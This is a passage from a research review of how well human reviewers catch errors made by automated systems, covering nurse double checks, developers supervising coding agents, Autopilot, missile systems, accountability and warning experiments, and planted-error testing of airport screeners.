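That paper also reports an experiment on second readers who reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a radiologist. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. These radiologists were apparently less easily misled by the AI's mistakes than by a colleague's. However, the AI's mistakes may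 have been easier to spot, since a false alarm can be easier to dismiss than a missed cancer is to find. Cancers were also much more common in this set of mammograms than in routine screening.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies of the practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses made the checks. None of the 13 measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

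Staff often don't carry out checks as the policy intended. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The researchers call this a primed check, and it closely resembles nonblinded checking.

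Where the hospital required double checks, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the result is compatible with odds from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, so there were few cases for comparison. The study can't rule out a useful benefit from primed checks, and 36 cases are far too few to judge independent checks.

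Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which a double-check was optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may be unsure about something in particular and point the colleague to it, whereas a compulsory check easily becomes routine. But the voluntary checks were not randomly assigned, and the nurses who made them may have been more careful in general or less rushed that day.

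Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. At face value, nurses would have to make about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, or about 124 hours of checking. That may be worth the time for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but it is hardly worth it for every tablet on the ward.

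Simulations avoid the problem of nurses choosing when to check. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one but still missed many. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers recorded 29 mistakes that nurses could still have corrected at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. Skipped checks therefore can't explain those 14 misses, although a resuscitation is also far more hurried than an ordinary drug round.

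Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion article by researchers in the field, describes an evaluation that found no increase in errors, deaths in hospital or length of stay after mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines were dropped. The evaluation covered 4,417 children over 40 months. The result is reassuring, but deaths from wrong doses are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed, and recorded errors may fall because fewer people are looking for them.

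The article attributes the poor record of double checks to social loafing. That may be right, but the ward studies measured errors, not effort. A second nurse who hears the answer before working it out can miss a mistake while trying as hard as ever. Hospital records don't help settle this, because a documented check is not necessarily an independent one, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out.

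Studies of double reading in mammography are also inconclusive. Cymek cites some in which two radiologists found slightly more cancers than one, another that found no difference, and another in which extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In a study that compared blinded with nonblinded reading, blinded pairs found marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. The laboratory finding that second inspectors can slacken when they see a good partner's results would explain this, but so would deference to a colleague's mistaken all-clear. None of these studies measured effort.

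### People who supervise coding agents

Software developers increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents, which write and change code on their own. The developers then decide whether to accept the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI about how closely they watch it. One watched YouTube while the agent worked, and another rarely looked at what an agent had done unless the result didn't work.

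The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each use a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two it passed the automatic check but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. This was a laboratory study with planted errors, so it can't show how often developers miss mistakes in their jobs, but it recorded participants' checking in unusual detail.

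In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got.

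| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised and fixed the defect through a targeted check | 26 |
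| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved no checking beyond the minimum. In the largest group, people checked, but in ways that could not have revealed the defect.

Programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair itself.

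Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is thin, because only six people contributed to the second figure. The two groups also total 13 fixes out of 35, but the paper elsewhere gives 40% for the same cases, which would be 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 2 of 11.

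Everyone in the study had the agent, so it's unclear from the results whether the same people would have written better code themselves. The tasks also had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Approval rates and missed errors

A company can easily count how often its developers approve the actions an agent proposes, but a high approval rate doesn't show whether they catch the mistakes. The same is true of the Catalan prison staff who nearly always agree with RisCanvi. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A developer who rejects those 20 approves 98% of the actions, as does one who rejects 20 harmless actions and lets every mistake through.

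The approval rate becomes informative once the company knows how often the agent makes mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were wrong and the developer approved 980, the developer approved at least 30 wrong actions. To estimate the agent's error rate, somebody has to recheck a random sample of its actions without relying on the developer's verdict.

It also matters whether the developer was allowing the agent to run a single command or accepting a finished piece of work. A developer who plans to test the finished code may reasonably approve every command along the way, unless one could do immediate damage, such as by deleting files. Final approvals can also hide successful review. If a developer spots a mistake, has the agent fix it and then accepts the code, the figures show only an approval.

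Counts of interventions are just as ambiguous. A developer may interrupt an agent because it has made a mistake, or because the developer has thought of something better. Few interruptions could mean that the developer wasn't paying attention or that the agent needed no help.

### Drivers who stop watching

After the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the US road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes and opened more than 40 investigations into accidents in which Autopilot features were reportedly in use. Kahn and colleagues report that the regulator's initial investigations found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The regulator also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

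That conclusion puts part of the responsibility on the manufacturer. If a company can foresee that drivers will stop watching, an instruction to keep watching is a weak safeguard. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions and some of the safety features. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation, which covered the update.

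The crash counts alone can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how many miles were driven with it and how often similar drivers crash on similar roads without it.

### Two missile systems

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS track incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services used similar systems in different ways.

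Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, since ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, which killed three people. A Pentagon advisory board found a chain of human and machine failures, and faulted the system's displays, software and operating philosophy. Other critics pointed to training that relied on rote drills. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot could not fire by itself, but having a human in the loop did not prevent the attack, because the operator confirmed it on a wrongly identified target.

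The Navy relied more on human judgment and had several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had been warned of a possible attack.

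In effect the crew overrode the system's correct information, but they seem to have done so by failing to take it in rather than by deciding it was wrong. Adding sailors might not have helped much, because the battle and the warnings shaped what everyone on board expected to see.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can push its people towards trusting a machine or towards trusting themselves, and that either can end in disaster. The accidents fit that conclusion but can't establish it. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of scepticism towards the machine dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew had been trained and may reflect lessons from the accident. The accidents also can't show which policy is safer, because the two services faced different threats and nobody has compared the number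 of accidents with the number of correct decisions.

### Pilots as the last safeguard

Human backup can also fail even without excessive trust in the machine. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after problems with MCAS, new software meant to prevent stalls. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not properly explained it to them. Boeing had counted on this human safeguard, but American accident investigators found that the pilots did not respond as the company had assumed when it assessed the danger.

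Human operators may also be a weaker safeguard when they lack practice. In 2009 ice on an Air France Airbus caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the plane and did not recover, despite a stall warning among many other alerts. The crash raised concern that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the skill to take over in an emergency.

One crash can't show that skills had declined, but there is some evidence of declining skills among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. That study had no random assignment, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

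### The accidents that people prevented

Accident reports leave out the cases in which a person prevented an accident. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 dangerous errors. If people catch 99% of them, 100 accidents follow, and if people catch half, 5,000 follow. In both cases, every accident report will describe someone who failed to intervene.

Kahn and colleagues quote a widely repeated claim with the same weakness, that human error alone causes 94% of crashes on American roads. Even if that were accurate, it would not show that people are bad at avoiding crashes, because it leaves out every crash that a driver prevented.

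Accident reports are much better at explaining how a particular check failed than at showing how often people succeed. They also cover rare disasters that no laboratory could stage. To estimate the success rate, an organisation would also have to record near misses, such as when a driver grabs the wheel or a missile crew refuses to fire. It would then have to work out what the machine would have done next, since some of those interventions stop a machine that was about to act correctly.

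## Tests of ways to keep reviewers checking

Most proposals for improving human review involve asking reviewers to pay more attention. Others change the work itself, for example by having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's output. Most of the experiments test asking for more attention, which is usually easier than changing the work.

### Having to explain a decision

Reviewers are accountable when they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. Accountability should reduce loafing and diffusion of responsibility, because a reviewer can't leave the explaining to a partner or a machine. It also raises the reviewer's stake. In the earlier example, a reviewer who felt a tenth of the harm skipped a £1 check because it seemed worth only 90p. A reviewer who felt a fifth of the harm would value the same check at £1.80 and do it.

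In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. What people have to account for probably matters, because missing the machine's mistakes lowers both overall performance and accuracy. A caseworker who has to account only for the number of files closed has a reason to check less.

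In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays, using simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

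These results may be compatible, since professional pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, and an experimenter's request may add little to that. The finding about felt accountability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and a conscientious pilot might both check more and feel more accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" signs that had not been there. An organisation that asks reviewers to justify themselves may therefore hear sincere but mistaken accounts of what their checks found, and should compare those accounts with a log.

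In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. Accountability probably helped people catch the less reliable aid's mistakes, though the gap would also have closed if accountability had made users of the better aid less accurate. Each of the four groups had only about 13 students, so chance could have strongly affected the results.

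Reminding people of their responsibility may do less. In *Check the box!*, researchers gave people an AI dashboard for shortlisting job applicants. They told one group that the system could make errors, told another that the decision was their responsibility, and gave a third only general information. The warning about errors increased checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Wilkins defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. This distinction may explain the result, because a reminder of responsibility doesn't mean that anyone will ask for an explanation.

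People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't establish that the warning led to better choices. The researchers also recommend summarising the data less heavily, partly because people spent less time on the part of the dashboard with the summaries. But a good summary should take less time to read, so time alone is a poor measure of care.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on accountability, with six experiments and 1,370 participants. In one, people imagined working for a marketing agency that used AI to write social-media posts for a clothes shop. Some were told to verify every post thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. People with less accountability were more likely to approve output that contained errors. The order to verify, rather than accountability itself,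 may explain part of the difference.

Another of the six experiments compared accountability for results with accountability for following a procedure. Complacency made people more inclined to accept the AI's errors, but this effect was weaker when they had to answer for results. Le and Kunz suggest that people who answer only for the procedure can mistake completing the steps for checking. In a further experiment, complacency made people less willing to check the AI, and this effect was stronger when their work was interdependent with that of colleagues, as the theory of loafing predicts. That experiment measured willingness in an imagined job, which is weaker evidence than the number of errors people catch in a real one.

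It is also unclear how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, and that most sessions were short. In Wilkins' own experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner while no such figure was in the room. Those who expected an interview afterwards shared different amounts and got different scores from those who believed nobody was collecting data. The game did not measure whether people caught a machine's mistakes. At work, somebody has to spend time listening to reviewers' explanations, and reviewers will probably notice if nobody does.

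### Warnings about particular cases

In Skitka's crew experiment, adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no significant effect. The word appeared on both correct and incorrect messages, so it didn't indicate which ones to check. A warning can direct attention only if it appears more often when the machine is wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning for doctors using AI. The 72 doctors, all with training in AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. The warning, shown to half the doctors, gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Doctors who saw it scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone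 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three altered recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. With an AI that was wrong in one case in 20, the average gain would be less than one point. Every doctor had access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors who got the warning did better than they would have without the AI. It also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

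According to the trial's registered plan, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Averaging was meant to reduce the effect of one model's misplaced confidence, but one of the three models had also supplied the advice.

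Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and GPT-5.1 is 95% confident in a wrong recommendation. The light turns red only if the other two models' confidence averages less than 72.5%. If one of them makes the same mistake and is also 95% confident, the third must be less than 50% confident for the light to turn red. This problem would probably be worse in a clinic than it was in the trial, because GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes rather than errors the researchers had inserted.

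A warning system that misses too many errors can do harm, because reviewers may check less carefully when they see no red warning. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of an AI's errors without warnings. With warnings, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest. The system then helps only if it marks more than a third of the errors red, which it may not do if its raters share most of the AI's weaknesses.

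False warnings are the other drawback. Suppose the system marks 80% of wrong recommendations red, and 10% of correct ones. Then 89% of red lights would be correct in a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, but only 30% would be in a clinic where the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, describes the cry-wolf effect, in which many false alarms can lead operators to ignore alarms altogether. Doctors who took red lights seriously for six cases might stop doing so after a month.

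### Explaining the machine's output

An explanation could help by making a check cheaper. In the earlier example, a £1 check broke even when the machine erred in one case in 450. If an explanation points the reviewer to the relevant line in a file and cuts the cost to 20p, the check breaks even when the machine errs in one case in 2,250.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

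The review gives no single estimate of the effect, and the studies differ in what they count as an explanation. It also excluded conference papers, where researchers publish much of the work on how people use AI. Its conclusion still makes sense, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer gives the reviewer more to read and another reason to agree, and it may take longer to refute than the answer alone. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that lead people to verify the output for themselves. Reviewers would then do more of the work and save less time by using the machine.

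One way to keep reviewers checking is to show them arguments for both sides. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 192 online participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answers first, then discussed the questions with an AI and could change their minds. They knew the AI was usually right, and its direct answer was right for three of the four questions. Before the discussion, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

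Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. But it helped people on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the AI's answer, which led to some mistakes because the AI was usually right. Their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right.

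### Judging a case before seeing the advice

Everyone in that experiment decided first but still deferred to the AI. On average, they gave the AI's answer a probability of 53% before the discussion and 81% afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%.

The AI's direct answer was wrong 192 times, once per participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those cases (38%). In 20 of the 72, the AI had supported the right answer during the discussion. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on a machine that is 75% accurate, a reviewer has to be more than three times as likely.

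These results don't show that deciding first is useless, because the experiment had no comparison group of people who saw the AI's answer before forming a view. The evidence from the West Point cadets has the same gap, since they also answered before they saw any advice.

Doing more research after seeing an answer may not help much either. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They estimated the probability of each answer, read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers' final answers were right on 73% of questions with the suggestions and 74% without, while the AI alone was right on 75%. The process cost $17.50 per question and was no more accurate than using the AI alone.

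Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have taken each one they verified as support for the conclusion. A $15 bonus for each correct answer in the second stage of the experiment didn't remove the problem.

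A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two did worse than almost all of them. The group was too small to conclude much from, and the experimenters had not assigned its members at random. But the wide spread in their scores is what one would expect if people who see the same advice end up thinking alike.

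Independent judgments are valuable because disagreements show which answers need another check. Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time answer the same two-choice questions separately, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 61.5% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers are right. If a third checker then decides the remaining 38.5% and gets three-quarters of them right, overall accuracy rises to 84%.

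That gain takes a lot of work, because a person has to judge every case in full and someone else has to settle more than a third of them. The disputed questions will also tend to be hard, so the third checker may do worse than in this calculation. The calculation also depends on a rule that keeps the first judgment on record and sends disagreements to someone else. If the first person can change their answer after seeing the AI's, most of the disagreements may disappear before anyone else learns of them.

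### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Airports measure what their security screeners miss by adding stored images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of a small share of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. The system records whether the screener reports each one. When screeners report a threat, they learn at once whether it was planted. The planted images make targets less rare and give screeners regular feedback, so they could reduce both the vigilance decrement and learned carelessness. They also make each screener's performance visible, which should discourage loafing.

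Planting errors could also help people who review a machine that seldom fails, since they may otherwise check hundreds of outputs without finding one. If the organisation plants errors in 3% of outputs, the reviewer has about 15 to find in the first 500.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out whether the screeners' scores measured anything useful. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. For decisions that affect a screener's job, the usual recommendation is a reliability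 of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images, or about 16,600 bags.

The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items overall. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of catching an item. But screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats. An earlier study at an international airport found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic.

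Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't, so their results can't show that planting improves detection. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with the images. The X-ray machines also had no automatic explosives detection, so the screeners searched unaided and nobody could have observed automation bias.

An office could still use the method by planting wrong outputs among those a reviewer checks. If the reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. If they caught 12 of 20, the range would be about 39% to 81%. The office should also include outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The airport's scores had this weakness because they left out false alarms.

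Planting errors also has drawbacks. If a reviewer misses one, the office must remove it before it affects a real person. Realistic errors take expert time to make, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. At airports, screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests as well.

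### Giving the reviewer different work

Asking reviewers to pay more attention won't help if they don't have time to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI seemed likely to make, or to make sure borderline students got a fair grade.

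Participants also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find mistakes. Faas and colleagues used the workshops to collect ideas for better interfaces, such as a clearer role for the overseer and more contact with colleagues. They did not measure whether these ideas would help people catch more errors. The participants' frustration may have come largely from the time limit.

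Checking fewer cases more carefully can catch more errors. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Checking them all would allow 36 seconds each, and might find 40% of the errors, or 20. If the reviewer instead spent three minutes on each of the 200 riskiest outputs, which contained 35 of the errors, and found 80% of those, they would catch 28. This plan fails if the organisation can't tell which outputs are risky. If the 200 contained only 20 errors, the reviewer would find 16, fewer than by checking everything.

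The best cases to send to reviewers are those where the reviewer has information the machine lacks. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the benefit of selecting cases this way for radiologists but did not test it. Reviewers who know that every case they receive is suspicious might also overrule too many correct outputs. A proper test would assign all cases to some reviewers and only selected cases to others, give both groups the same total time, and count the errors left in the whole set, including those in cases nobody read.

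### Problems the machine does not flag

Omission errors are harder to reduce because the reviewer has no signal of where to look. In the insurance example, the 855 claims that the machine doesn't flag contain only 15 frauds. An unaided person who reads them all finds about seven, or one for every 122 claims read.

Few of the remedies have faced this kind of test.

| Remedy | Evidence on problems that the machine did not flag |
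|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | No reduction in Skitka's crew experiment, although commission errors fell |
| Accountability | Fewer omission errors in the experiment from 2000, but imposed accountability had no significant effect on pilots |
| Traffic-light warnings | The trial with 72 doctors tested only wrong recommendations |
| Arguments for both answers | The experiment tested only wrong answers |
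| Planted errors | They measure omissions well at airports, but the study did not test whether they reduce them |

Warnings and explanations are poorly suited to preventing omission errors because they normally accompany an output. When a prescribing system raises no alert, there is nothing to highlight or explain. A second machine could check the cases the first did not flag, but this would help only if it misses different errors.

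Judging cases before seeing the machine's output suits the problem better, because the reviewer has to search every case. However, it takes nearly as much work as doing the job without the machine. Rechecking only the unflagged cases that came closest to a flag takes less work. If the 200 unflagged claims with the highest scores contain 10 of the 15 missed frauds, a person who reads those 200 finds between four and five, or about one for every 43 claims read. The five frauds outside those 200 still get through unless somebody also reads some of the claims that the machine scored as safe.
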